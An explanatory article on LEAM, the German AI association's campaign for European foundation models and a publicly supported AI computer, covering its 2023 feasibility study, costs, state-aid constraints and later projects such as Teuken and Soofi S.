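# LEAM: the German campaign for European large AI models

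## How the campaign began and why it wanted European models

LEAM, short for Large European AI Models, is a German campaign for AI models made in Europe and for a publicly supported computer to train them on. The KI Bundesverband, a trade association of German AI companies, launched it in June 2021. The best-known large models of the time came from the United States and China, and the association feared that European industry would come to depend on them. In January 2023 it published a feasibility study on the computer, commissioned by the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (the economics ministry).

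### Foundation models, GPUs and digital sovereignty

A foundation model, which LEAM calls a "large AI model", is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that others then adapt to many uses. To make a language model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through a neural network and adjusts the network until it predicts missing or following words well. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the right answers. A company can then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on its own examples, such as customer reviews that staff have marked as positive or negative. Fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of the original effort, according to the KI Bundesverband's 2023 feasibility study, *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*.

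So very few organisations can carry out the first step, but a great many can carry out the second if they have access to the model. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an interface, where customers send in data and receive an answer. Others publish the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable machines can download and run a copy.

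"Suitable machines" means GPUs, the processors developers use to train and run large models. Suppliers sell AI computing by the GPU-hour, one GPU used for one hour, and a large model needs a great many GPU-hours. Digital sovereignty, the campaign's watchword, is the ability of a state, its firms and its citizens to act in digital matters without depending on suppliers they cannot influence or replace.

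### The association behind it

The KI Bundesverband is a fairly small lobby. It had 442 members in February 2023 and spent between €10,001 and €20,000 on lobbying in 2022, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists (*KI Bundesverband e.V*, 2023). It declared no public grants above €20,000 for that year, but the declaration covers only grants, so it doesn't show what the ministry paid for the study.

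It has since grown to 635 members, according to the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V* (2026), which also lists lobbying costs of €70,001 to €80,000 for 2025 and membership fees as the main source of money. A wholly owned subsidiary also lobbies, and the Lobbyregister's *Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2026) lists public grants first among the subsidiary's funding sources.

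Large companies could not join the KI Bundesverband until it changed its statutes in 2026, as it announced in *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). During the LEAM years it therefore represented mainly start-ups and smaller AI firms, and it had to recruit large industrial companies as outside supporters.

### From six demands to one computer

A position paper of May 2021 came first. On 30 June Jörg Bienert, then the association's president, presented LEAM at the European AI Forum, a conference that AI associations from eight European countries organised. In its launch statement KI Bundesverband (2021) made six demands:

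- large training datasets that comply with European data protection law
- continued support for European AI research
- a "hyperscale" computing infrastructure, comparable to that of the largest cloud companies, following the standards of the European data project Gaia-X
- organisations and processes to keep improving the models after their first release
- open-source models, free to access, so that European companies can build on them
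- methods, criteria and benchmark datasets for testing models against European values

The campaign also wanted the models to cover all European languages fully, according to the OECD's *LEAM* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies.

Computing was one of six items in June, but by autumn it was the main one. The KI Bundesverband invited researchers and companies to a workshop in Berlin and published the outcome on 5 October 2021, while the parties were holding their first exploratory talks on a new federal government. Its *Deutsches KI-Ökosystem fordert die zukünftige Bundesregierung zu schnellem Handeln auf* (2021) called energy-efficient AI computing, open to science, industry and start-ups, LEAM's central demand and asked for a preliminary study soon. Bienert, who had spoken of a sovereign Europe in June, now wanted the next German government to act and the German AI ecosystem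 to be independent and competitive.

Some 40 representatives of business, science and society then drew up a concept paper, published in June 2022. The internet industry association eco summarised it in *Why We Need a High-Performance AI Data Centre in Europe* (2022). The concept paper proposed a dedicated data centre that would match the best laboratories abroad from its first day, and a separate organisation that would make the resulting models available to companies, researchers and public bodies for fine-tuning and everyday use.

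The concept paper estimated that the data centre would cost about €300 million to build and €20 million a year to run. The AfD, an opposition party, brought those figures to parliament in a written question. In its printed reply, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz* (March 2023), the federal government called the €300 million plausible but committed no money. By then, the feasibility study had produced a new cost estimate for the plan.

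### Who supported LEAM, and what they stood to gain

The October statement lists 17 workshop participants and supporters. They include Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that builds language models, and researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute. The list also includes eco, several universities and start-ups, and two user companies (the digital arm of the retailer REWE and Deutsche Telekom's T-Labs).

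Aleph Alpha's interest in LEAM was the most mixed. The company had raised €28 million and trained Luminous, the only German model in the feasibility study's international comparison. According to the study's company profile, Aleph Alpha could benefit by using LEAM's computer to support research and open-source projects, and its smaller customers without their own data centres could run models there. But free models from LEAM would presumably have competed with the ones Aleph Alpha was selling.

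The research institutes stood to gain computing time and project money. The scientists interviewed for the study complained of complicated applications and long waits for existing machines. OpenGPT-X, a sister project to build an open European language model, gives an idea of the sums involved. Its budget was €19 million, of which €14.9 million was public money, and €6.3 million of that went to Fraunhofer, according to the science news service idw. The other partners included Aleph Alpha, DFKI, the association itself and Alexander Thamm GmbH, the data and AI company in which Bienert was a partner. The economics ministry also funded Fraunhofer's work on LEAM itself, which the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft lists as a separate project in *Large European AI Models*.

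eco represents the internet industry, for which a new data centre and the services around it would mean business, and it worked on the feasibility study too, as it reported in eco's *Digital Business Models*. The user companies wanted something different from all of these. For the study, the team interviewed AI and data managers at firms such as BASF, Bosch, Siemens and Allianz, and found that large companies had no ambition to build foundation models. They wanted to adapt existing ones to their own data, and often could not, because the models were available only through interfaces and the data would have had to leave Europe.

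These interests weaken the argument's evidence of demand, though they don't make the argument wrong. The study's survey of smaller firms went to 373 members of the association and 25 contacts of Merantix Momentum, one of the companies that worked on the study. Only 71 replied, and 73% of them rated foundation models as very important for the German economy, as one would expect from that group.

### The case for European capacity

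At the launch, Bienert said he feared that large models would soon replace other AI solutions. Earlier AI products each did one job, and their makers trained a separate model for each. A foundation model can do many of those jobs with little extra training, so products built on it can beat the specialised ones on cost or quality. His fear had some basis. In *We Need Large AI Models with European Values and Standards*, an interview in eco's dotmagazine, he counted more than 300 applications built on GPT-3, the language model released by the American company OpenAI in 2020.

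If that is right, it matters a great deal who makes the models. For the feasibility study, the association's team counted 125 foundation models published since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use. The team started from a 2022 dataset by Sevilla and colleagues, filtered it for foundation models and added recent releases. Of the 125 models, 73% came from the United States, 15% from China and 12% from other countries. Companies had developed 86% of them. In its press release, KI Bundesverband (2023) rounded the American share up to about 75%.

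Counting released models is a crude measure, because a minor copy counts as much as a breakthrough and the total is weak evidence of which models German firms used. Weighting copies and breakthroughs equally probably understates the imbalance, since every model the team classified as a breakthrough came from the United States or China.

Bienert's worry was that Europeans would build only the "front ends and workflows" and reach the AI itself through interfaces in the United States. The study team listed what users lose in that position:

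- **Content and language.** German and European subjects are thin in the training data, and the models work best in English or Chinese. Most European languages fare much worse than German or French.
- **Control.** Owners restrict how customers may retrain a model or build it into larger products. Some of the scientists interviewed added that further training was possible only on the big cloud companies' financial terms.
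- **Reliability and confidentiality.** Customers send their inputs to someone else, and they cannot be sure that a model they have spent money adapting will still be available in a few years.
- **Values.** Users cannot set their own corrections and filters for prejudiced or offensive output.

In its summary of the concept paper, eco described this as a choice between giving away valuable company data and not getting the full benefit of large models.

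The next concern was lock-in, which Bienert illustrated with Google in the foreword to the study. A 2002 *New York Times* article expressed doubt that the company would find a business model. Twenty years later, he wrote, hardly any online business could start without Google's advertising, and a European attempt at a search engine had failed. Europeans tolerated this because they trusted Google. Bienert then imagined Elon Musk taking over Google's parent company, and asked whether anyone could still use the internet sensibly without Google's services. His point was that customers may be content with a supplier for years and discover how dependent they are only when the supplier changes.

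The campaign concluded from this that Europe needed its own computing capacity. The study team thought existing scientific supercomputers were inadequate. With good planning, researchers could train another GPT-type model on them, but work at the front of the field consists of many short experiments with new designs. For that, a group needs continuous use of a big machine, and it can use a shared scientific computer only now and then. The team therefore thought the popular comparison with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was partly misleading, since physicists book CERN for a few very large experiments.

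### How well the argument holds

In response to a question from the AfD, the German government said it did not share the association's view that a lack of AI computing power acutely threatened digital sovereignty. It agreed that suppliers from outside Europe dominated the market, but cited Luminous as proof that alternatives existed. It had no information on how much German companies used American models or why. It also said Russia's war on Ukraine had shown that Germany and the EU must not depend one-sidedly on other countries or single companies, including in digital matters.

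The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "sovereignty". The German government defined it as the ability to act independently and securely within open markets, and explicitly not as self-sufficiency, so it did not see a large foreign market share as an emergency in itself. Still, its grounds for rejecting the alarm were weak. It mostly listed funding programmes, which showed that it was doing something about dependence but not that the dependence was small. The association had no usage figures either.

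The feasibility study called a monopoly in foundation models "rather unlikely" for the time being, whereas the January 2023 press release warned of monopoly-like clusters. Other developers had already published models comparable to GPT-3, among them Meta's OPT and GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI. The survey also suggests that openness mattered more to firms than nationality. Among the companies not yet working with foundation models (only about two dozen, judging by the percentages), some 58% said open-source models would change their minds, while 25% said European models would.

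This matters more now than it did in 2023, because American and Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download. If anything, displacement becomes more likely, since it is even harder for a small specialised product to compete with a good free model. The models still come from the same two countries, but a company that runs a copy on its own hardware keeps its data, pays for machines and electricity instead of a price the developer sets, and can keep using that copy whatever the developer does next. It is also less locked in, because switching to a rival's model is comparatively easy. Users can only partly improve language coverage and values through fine-tuning and filtering, because the original developer has already chosen the training data.

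The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT's *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, a study of language models in the federal administration, assesses sovereignty by three goals: the ability to switch, the ability to shape the technology, and influence over suppliers. An agency that runs exchangeable downloaded models on state hardware does well on switching and reasonably well on shaping, but it has almost no influence over the supplier.

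A European computer would not necessarily end the dependence. The government's innovation agency, SPRIND (2023), pointed out that Germany had to buy the necessary Nvidia GPUs mainly from the United States, so the new data centre would also depend on American suppliers. Computing power may not be the bottleneck either, and Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) criticised the EU's later plans for very large AI data centres for seeming to assume that it was. LEAM's own study team named expertise, infrastructure and data as requirements, and found that Germany and Europe had difficulties with all three.

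I think the campaign's best reply would be to concede the point about interfaces but still argue for the computer. Someone has to run the downloaded models, and *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025) treats data centres with modern AI chips as necessary for operating models as well as training them.

Training matters because foreign developers don't have to publish their next model, and a model downloaded today will be mediocre in two years, even if it is excellent now. The study team also argued that building even derivative models, unlike downloading them, gives people the experience they need to build later ones.

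That reply supports a more modest programme than the slogans of 2021 did. If models remain available to download, a computer for running and adapting them would cover most of what the user companies asked for. If they don't, Europe would need people who have recently trained large models. It also lacked a model to build on, since according to heise online's *Soofi*, a report on a later German project, no European language model was yet large enough to serve as a starting point for industry.

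## The 2023 feasibility study: the computer, its cost and its legal form

The feasibility study dealt mainly with how to build LEAM and much less with whether to. The economics ministry had commissioned it from the KI Bundesverband, the association that proposed LEAM, and the association announced the result on 24 January 2023. The study runs to more than 360 pages, including appendices.

### Who wrote it and whom they asked

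The KI Bundesverband led the study with eight partners: DFKI, Fraunhofer IAIS, eco, the AI companies Alexander Thamm, Merantix Momentum and Ubermetrics, and the law firms Fieldfisher and Simmons & Simmons. They read the literature, ran three online surveys and interviewed 71 people, according to the chapter on methods.

The surveys ran from 31 October to 23 November 2022. Small and medium-sized AI companies sent 71 replies, a response rate of 18%, and 21 AI researchers answered a separate survey. So few large companies answered the third survey that the team did not evaluate it and interviewed selected contacts instead. The interviews continued until 12 January 2023, twelve days before publication.

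The team decided which groups mattered and picked people from each, rather than sampling at random. The groups were large companies, AI researchers, data centre and hardware experts, and a mixed group that included AI initiatives and regional representatives. The 29 business interviewees came mostly from very large German companies, among them BMW, SAP and Deutsche Bahn, though the team also spoke to Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open models. This is a sensible way to find out what a computing centre should offer, but it can't show how many German companies would use one.

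### What companies and researchers wanted

Of the 71 AI companies, 36 already used foundation models and another 11 planned to. Some of the other percentages are based on fewer answers. The 73% who thought foundation models very important for the economy were 41 of 56 companies. Exactly 56 companies used the models, planned to use them or had begun to look into them, so the other 15, which had no such plans or didn't know the subject, were apparently not asked. The 41 companies make up 58% of all 71 respondents.

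Of the 56 companies, 36 were already using models they had adapted or were working on adapting them. Only 10 were using or developing foundation models of their own, and 31 had no plans for any or no interest. Twenty-four companies said what they would need before using foundation models, and each could name several conditions. Lower costs, available data and open-source models were mentioned 14 times each, but only nine companies named sufficient computing infrastructure.

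The large companies told the interviewers that general models often fell short of their quality standards and that they wanted models for whole industries, such as health, manufacturing and insurance. Bayer pointed out that American patient data differ from European, Asian or African data, so a model trained on one population does not simply transfer to another. Many interviewees said they would support LEAM and were open to a joint venture, but this general willingness was not a commitment to pay.

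Researchers asked above all for easily accessible computing infrastructure and carefully selected training data in many European languages. They thought Germany could compete internationally only in skills, creativity and education. The team recommended starting with multilingual language models, partly because demand for these was highest and earlier EU projects had already collected suitable text.

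These findings are a more direct argument for open models, and for help with adapting them, than for a very large training computer. The team answered that someone has to train a good European model before anyone can adapt it.

### The machine

The computer would have had 560 servers (nodes) with eight GPUs each, or 4,480 GPUs in total. The team modelled it on Selene, a supercomputer belonging to the American chip company Nvidia. They based the cost estimate on Nvidia's A100 chips but expected the faster H100 to replace them during 2023.

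LEAM would have rented space in an existing data centre, because a new building would have cost too much and taken too long. Cooling would have limited the choice of data centre. A cabinet holding four of the newer nodes gives off up to 36 kilowatts of heat, but air cooling can remove only about 20, and very few data centres had liquid cooling.

No existing facility came close to the planned size, according to the KI Bundesverband. The supercomputing centre in Stuttgart could offer at most 192 GPUs at once, on which a single training run would have taken 675 days. The experts interviewed knew of no commercial provider in Europe with about 4,500 GPUs of the latest generation in one data centre. The connections between data centres were too slow to spread a run over several of them. Providers would probably have built the capacity for a customer with a long contract, though the team expected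 that to cost more.

The study is less clear about how much the new computer could have achieved, because it gives two very different training times. In the technical chapter, one run takes 694 hours on 560 of the most powerful nodes available, and a finished model needs four runs, or 115 days. The team derived this from public information about GPT-3. In the cost chapter, a run for a model of GPT-3's size takes 1 to 1.5 weeks (168 to 252 hours) on Selene. The first estimate is roughly three to four times the second, even though it assumes newer and faster chips.

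The difference matters because the campaign argued that good research needs many experiments. The plan reserved 80% of the computer's time for open research and development. At 694 hours per run, that would have allowed about ten runs a year, enough for two finished models with a little time left over. At 1 to 1.5 weeks per run, it would have allowed 28 to 42 runs. The shorter estimate also cuts the time per run at Stuttgart to five to eight months, but the centre could not have given one project all its AI nodes for that long.

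### What it would cost and what it could earn

The team calculated costs for four years, the period over which it wrote off the hardware.

| Item | Assumption | € million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | €260 million over four years | 65.0 |
| Electricity | 4,200 kilowatts, €0.35 per kilowatt-hour | 19.3 |
| Space for the computer | 280 cabinets at €400 a month | 1.3 |
| Staff | 60 people at €150,000 | 9.0 |
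| Offices | 600 square metres at €30 a month | 0.2 |
| Total | | 94.9 |

Over four years this comes to €379.5 million, which the team rounded to €380 million.

The electricity figure is too high by the team's own assumptions. The team multiplied the peak load of 4,200 kilowatts by the 8,760 hours in a year, the price and a factor of 1.5 for cooling and other overheads, but expected the average load to be only 65% of the peak. At that average load, electricity would cost €12.6 million a year, and the four-year total would fall to about €352 million. The factor of 1.5 was also cautious, since data centre operators reported about 1.1 for new water-cooled systems.

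Other omissions make the budget understate the cost. It has no line for interest, for acquiring training data or for the researchers who would design the models. If the hardware is worth nothing after four years, the centre would also need a new computer in the fifth year.

For the income side, the study calculated the cost of a GPU-hour. The computer's 4,480 GPUs could supply about 39 million GPU-hours a year. Dividing the yearly infrastructure cost of €88.7 million by that capacity gives roughly €2.25 per GPU-hour. This price covers the cost only if every GPU is busy all the time. At 80% use, the cost would rise to about €2.80.

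The team assumed that LEAM could sell 20% of the capacity, or 7.85 million GPU-hours. At €2.25 per GPU-hour, that would bring in €17.7 million, although the study gives €14.5 million. Training and adapting models for customers would bring in €2.6 million, and consulting another €2.6 million. The total would be €22.8 million, or 24% of yearly costs, but only 21% with the study's lower figure for computing sales.

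Someone would therefore have had to find more than €70 million a year. The projected consulting and training income also depends on all 20 members of the service team spending 80% of their working days on paying customers, which would have left them little time for the open models.

The KI Bundesverband also costed an alternative, in which a cloud company would build the computer and LEAM would promise to buy 60% of its capacity for four years. This would have cost €59.4 million a year, much less than the main plan, because LEAM would have got only 60% of the computing. The price per GPU-hour was the same. The advantage was that LEAM would not have had to raise €260 million at the start. The company would have carried the risk of finding customers for the rest, and might well have wanted a higher price in return.

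The comparison with Stuttgart contains a larger mistake. The team put the GPU cost of four training runs there at €1.26 million, which would make LEAM's computer look far more expensive. It had multiplied the running time by the hourly price of one node, although the runs would use all 24 of Stuttgart's AI nodes. The correct cost is about €30 million, close to the roughly €28 million that the same runs would cost on LEAM's computer at €2.25 per GPU-hour.

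### How state-aid law produced the 80/20 split

State aid is public support that favours particular businesses and can distort trade in the EU. EU law forbids it unless an exception applies, and a government that has paid unlawful aid must recover the money. This was a problem for LEAM because a subsidised computer would compete with commercial cloud providers.

The legal chapter sets out a three-step test. The first step is to determine whether the government's money counts as state aid. If it does, a general exemption may still cover it. If no exemption applies, the government needs approval from the European Commission, a slow and complicated procedure that the team wanted to avoid.

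Under the first step, an organisation counts as an undertaking because of what it does, whatever its legal form, so the same centre can be an undertaking when it rents out GPUs but not when it does research for everyone's benefit. Under the Commission's 2022 framework for research aid, developing software for release as open source is a non-economic activity. The team concluded that the government could probably pay for such work in full, without approval. Consulting and renting out computing time, however, are economic activities.

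A centre that does both must normally keep separate accounts, so that public money doesn't cover commercial losses. It must charge commercial customers the market price, or its full costs plus a reasonable profit. But the framework has an exception for research infrastructure. According to the KI Bundesverband's summary, the centre's funding can fall outside state-aid law altogether if commercial use is a sideline closely tied to the main activity, uses the same staff and equipment, and takes up no more than 20% of yearly capacity.

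This is why the plan gave 80% of the computer to open research and development and 20% to commercial use. It is also why the team divided the proposed LEAM service centre into two organisations:

- **The LEAM institute** would live on public money, direct the development of foundation models and release them as open source. It would have to put large purchases out to public tender and pay public-sector salaries.
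- **The service company** would adapt and run models for customers, rent out GPUs and give advice, mostly at commercial prices. Private investors, companies or a partnership with the state could own it, and it could pay market salaries.

A separate company would simplify the accounts and help with recruitment. The lawyers suggested that it could give the institute's staff second jobs to top up their pay, a practice already familiar in German research.

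The split was awkward for the large companies the team had interviewed. To adapt a model to confidential data and keep the result to themselves, they would have had to use the commercial fifth, because the other four fifths were open only to companies willing to publish their work. One fifth amounts to 896 GPUs running all year, which might have been enough at first, since adapting a model takes far less computing than training it. But if demand had grown, the centre could not have sold more time to reduce its deficit without losing the concession on which its public funding relied.

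### Who would pay

Full public funding would have made the project secure and independent of the market once parliament had approved the money. The drawbacks were slow procurement, uncompetitive salaries, the limit on commercial use and vulnerability to changes of government.

Private funding would have removed most of these restrictions, but the team thought it unlikely that investors would pay for everything. The sums exceeded what most German and European venture capital funds invest, and the business was risky. A private owner would also have had good reason to put paying customers ahead of open models and to neglect small languages with few buyers. Under an EU exemption for research infrastructure, the state could have paid up to half the investment cost of LEAM's hardware, or €130 million, without prior approval. Private owners would have paid the other half.

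The team chose a mixture in which the state would fund the institute and private money could go into the service company. A mixed company could do more commercial work if its private owners covered any losses. But it would need long negotiations, and public hiring rules would apply again if the state's share exceeded 50%. The mixture would not have changed the balance of costs and income much, because most of the cost came from the 80% of computing time that earned little or nothing.

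Two further proposals would have needed public money. In an "anchor project", companies and researchers would jointly build a first open foundation model using the results of OpenGPT-X, assemble a body of training text and test the centre's procedures. Start-ups would receive compute vouchers, which were public credits for adapting models or developing small ones. The study did not specify the size of the voucher programme. Any vouchers spent at the centre would have counted as sales in its accounts, so the private share of its income could have been even lower than in the figures above.

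### How independent the study was

The association was assessing its own proposal, and most of its partners could expect to gain from a favourable answer. One of them was Alexander Thamm, where Bienert was a partner. The study also includes short interviews with German companies as examples of users. Three of those companies, Alexander Thamm, Merantix Momentum and Ubermetrics, had helped to write the study, and the interviewers asked them the leading question of how European models with high data protection standards and minimal bias would help them.

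These interests probably affected the choice of questions more than the calculations. Both cost scenarios assume a computer with about 4,500 GPUs, and neither gives the cost of a smaller one for adapting already published models, although that was closer to what most of the companies wanted. The numerical mistakes don't consistently favour LEAM and look like the result of haste. The electricity error makes the computer look more expensive, the sales error makes its income look smaller, and the Stuttgart error makes an existing alternative look far too cheap. The team also printed its assumptions and the raw survey answers, which allows readers to find such errors.

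The only outside judgement on the cost was a brief one from the German government. In March 2023 it called €300 million plausible, but that was the construction cost in the 2022 concept paper, not the study's €380 million. Adding four years of the concept paper's running costs, at €20 million a year, also brings the total to €380 million, so the government's view lends some support to the overall price. However, the government did not share the association's alarm about digital sovereignty, so its view does not support the case for building the computer.

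## What governments and LEAM's partners built after the study

Nobody built the computer that LEAM proposed, but companies in Germany have access to far more AI computing in late 2026 than they had in January 2023. Most of the new capacity came from programmes that did not originate with LEAM. A consortium led by the association has also trained a foundation model for German and English.

### How the government's review ended

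The AfD asked Germany's federal government nine questions about funding, ownership, location and alternatives. The government replied in March 2023 with one paragraph and did not commit either way. It said it was examining the study's options in technical and legal detail, including European funding and the use of data centres that already existed or were under construction, but it set no deadline.

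On a smaller scale, the research ministry was spending €55 million until 2025 on four AI service centres, which give universities and companies, especially small companies, computing time and help in using it. The programme started in November 2022, two months before the study came out, so the study cannot have caused it.

In August, KI Bundesverband (2023) welcomed the research ministry's new action plan for AI but complained that Germany needed implementation more than strategy papers. The government had raised the budget of its AI strategy from €3 billion to €5 billion in 2020, but it had spent only €1.28 billion by May 2023, and the draft budget for 2024 contained marked cuts. The association also wanted a few internationally visible projects, a category that included LEAM, instead of many small ones scattered across ministries.

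In *KI-Rechnerinfrastruktur in Deutschland*, published in May 2024, the research and economics ministries accepted much of the association's diagnosis. They found that researchers were well supplied with computing power, although the national supercomputers were fully booked. They also found that companies had too little capacity for large generative models, and that a German start-up could train a GPT-type model only on the machines of the big American cloud providers. The ministries saw this as a problem because those providers would earn money from potential competitors and gain access to their know-how. A year earlier, the government had denied that a lack of computing power acutely threatened digital sovereignty.

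But the ministries did not accept LEAM's proposal. They listed it among other conceivable measures and called a public-private AI centre possible in principle, but probably complex and hardly feasible in the short term. State-aid law limited what the government could pay for, budgets were tight, and chips were expensive and hard to get. A new centre would also need staff and enough users. Companies might not pay their share once they knew the state was ready to invest.

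The study team had wanted to rent space in an existing data centre, so the ministries' worry about how long a new one would take did not apply to its plan. The worry about private money is harder to answer, because the team expected customers to cover only about a quarter of the yearly costs.

The ministries had no reliable figure for demand either. They decided against a representative survey because companies might invent needs in the hope of subsidies, and the surveys in LEAM's study are open to the same suspicion. Instead they wanted to open existing machines to more users and see how much capacity those users requested. This was cheaper and quicker than building new machines first, but it measures only demand from companies that find the existing ones suitable.

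### Four requests and their nearest equivalents

| LEAM's request | What came closest | Scale | Main difference from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI computer open to companies | JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich | About 24,000 GPUs | Mainly for research |
| | Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich | Up to 10,000 GPUs announced | A commercial service |
| Open European models | Teuken | 7 billion parameters | Small |
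| | Soofi S | 31.6 billion parameters | No general release by mid-October 2026 |
| Compute vouchers | Reserved time on EU supercomputers | Up to 20% of computing time | Usable only on those machines |
| A service organisation | Four AI service centres | €55 million | Access and advice, with no mandate to build large models |
| | Center for Sovereign AI | About €130 million of public money planned | Funding unclear |

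### Public supercomputers and their rules for companies

The JUPITER supercomputer has more than five times the 4,480 GPUs that LEAM planned. EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and its member states, chose Jülich as the site in June 2022, half a year before the study, and the machine opened in September 2025.

For a company, however, the number of GPUs matters less than the rules for using them. Germany's three national supercomputing centres, including Jülich, give computing time mainly to peer-reviewed research projects. Companies can join these projects, but when the centres sell time for competitive use, they face the same 20% limit that shaped LEAM's plan. In 2024 only Stuttgart allowed commercial use, and the ministries wanted the other centres to allow it too.

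EuroHPC's new access rules helped start-ups more. From the beginning of 2024 it reserved up to 20% of the time on its computers for AI work by researchers and companies, particularly start-ups and small firms. They can apply every two months instead of every six, and reviewers check relevance and feasibility without ranking the applications. On JUPITER, a fifth of the time would equal about 4,800 GPUs running all year, or 2,400 if the rule covers only the half of the machine that EuroHPC allocates. Either figure is well above the 896 GPUs that LEAM could have offered commercially, but companies and academics from all over Europe share the time.

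In July 2024 the EU gave EuroHPC the task of setting up AI Factories, centres that combine access to a public supercomputer with support services for AI companies. Jülich and Stuttgart each host one. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which would be far larger than the computer LEAM proposed.

Fraunhofer IAIS, a LEAM partner, and AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, had already obtained a grant of 8.8 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. The grant was for EuroLingua-GPT, a project to train open models in European languages. MareNostrum 5 has 4,480 GPUs, the same number LEAM planned, so the grant was about 22% of what such a machine can supply in a year. At the study's price of €2.25 per GPU-hour, those hours would have cost nearly €20 million. But this was a research grant, and a company with a confidential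 product could not have counted on a similar one.

The EuroHPC scheme that most resembles LEAM is its plan for two "industrial computers", which companies may use for product development as well as research. A consortium of companies chooses the design and sets the access rules for its own share. In return, the consortium pays most of the cost, whereas LEAM had asked the state to do so. For the first machine, the EU offered 35% of the investment, within a budget of €35 million, and left the consortium to pay the rest and all running costs.

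### A private computer in Munich

The largest step towards the computer LEAM wanted came from a company, Deutsche Telekom, which opened its Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026 with Nvidia and the data centre firm Polarise as partners (Farrant, 2026, *Germany unveils its first AI factory in boost for European digital sovereignty*). Despite the article's headline, it isn't one of the EU's AI Factories. Telekom and Nvidia had announced up to 10,000 GPUs, more than twice the number LEAM planned.

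This supports the study team's guess that a provider would build such a centre if customers committed to using it, and it weakens the case for a publicly owned one. It doesn't show whether start-ups can afford to use one. Germany also still depends on American chips, and the government deepened that dependence in October 2026 by announcing a cooperation with Nvidia, reportedly worth several hundred million euros, to bring more of the company's chips to Germany. Siemens and Telekom are to take part.

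*Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) presents the separate opinions that researchers gave the Science Media Center, a German press service for science, about that deal. The researchers disagreed over how much computing matters. Patrick Glauner, an AI professor in Deggendorf, thought capital, entrepreneurship and lighter regulation mattered more than computing capacity. He wanted Europe to concentrate on efficient models and industrial applications instead of ever larger language models. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich said that anyone who wants to shape AI independently must be able to run powerful computers, even if they use American chips for now. But he also warned that leading language models cost far more to develop, run and secure than models for other kinds of data. Neither was commenting on LEAM, but Glauner's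 objection applies to its plan, which put most of the money into one machine. Ommer's view supports having the machine, but not necessarily using it to develop the largest language models.

### From Teuken to Soofi

OpenGPT-X, LEAM's sister project, delivered an open model first. In November 2024 Fraunhofer IAIS and its partners published Teuken, which they trained from the start on all 24 official EU languages. The project used JUWELS, an older scientific supercomputer in Jülich with 3,744 GPUs in its main AI module. Teuken met the campaign's demand for openness and broad language coverage, but it had only 7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 four years earlier.

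SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) was meant to provide its successor. The association leads the consortium, and the economics ministry funded the project with €20 million until July 2026 through the European initiative 8ra, according to TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe* (2026). Leibniz University Hannover, a consortium member, contracted Deutsche Telekom to provide the computing. When Deutsche Telekom (2025) announced the contract in November 2025, the goal was a model with around 100 billion parameters.

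The first result, Soofi S, is about a third of that size. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each piece of text through only a few of its parts. Only 3.2 billion of the model's 31.6 billion parameters are active at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it. The team trained it in Munich from 24 March to 13 May 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia GPUs, using about 27 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

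Training Soofi S took about 253,000 GPU-hours. LEAM's study had estimated roughly 3.1 million, more than twelve times as many, for a single run of a GPT-3-type model. Much faster chips and the model's efficient design explain most of the gap. A machine with 4,480 of the chips used in Munich could have finished the training in under two and a half days. So, at least by 2026, training a useful open model did not require a computer of LEAM's size. But the study's argument was about continuous experiments at the front of the field, and Soofi S is not a frontier model.

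Fraunhofer IAIS did the largest share of the technical work. It supplied all three technical leads and five of the eleven core team members. DFKI had one core member, who also worked at TU Darmstadt, as well as a contributor and two advisers. TU Darmstadt's group built a pipeline for collecting and checking training data and is developing a version of the model that reasons in steps.

On the consortium's own tests, Soofi S averaged 70.1 points in English and 79.1 in German, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026). It beat every other fully open model in the comparison, including the Swiss Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters. Most developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data, so many strong rivals don't count as fully open. Soofi S compares less well with those rivals, scoring 56 on German competition mathematics, while Alibaba's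 Qwen3.5 scored 76.5 and Google's Gemma 3 scored 65.6. Soofi S is also weak at recalling facts and at picking out frequent words from long texts.

The team adopted the network design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano without changes. That makes Soofi S less independent than the word "sovereign" implies, but it also lets researchers measure the effect of the extra German text by comparing the two models, which differ mainly in their training data. The comparison shows a gain of 15.1 points in German language proficiency and no loss in English.

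Soon after publication, outside users found rephrased questions from GPQA, a science test, in the training data. The team had not noticed them during training, and outsiders could find them only because the team had disclosed its data. The consortium removed GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the results for all 16 models, and the ranking stayed the same.

In July the project said on its website, Soofi, that there had been no general release and that the team was concentrating on tests with industrial partners, although several headlines that month announced a release. The consortium was still preparing one in September, according to Ermisch (2026) in *AI made in Germany*, and on 19 October the Science Media Center expected publication "soon". A larger model, Soofi L, was in training in July. By September, Bienert was discussing larger models only as a possibility if the project continued.

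Bienert had a new argument for continuing after American authorities blocked foreign companies' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overnight in June 2026. He called it a wake-up call. The ban resembled the Google scenario in his foreword to the study. A downloaded Chinese or French model would have protected customers just as well against such a ban, but Soofi S also gives them training data they can inspect.

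### Aleph Alpha gives up, and returns under a new owner

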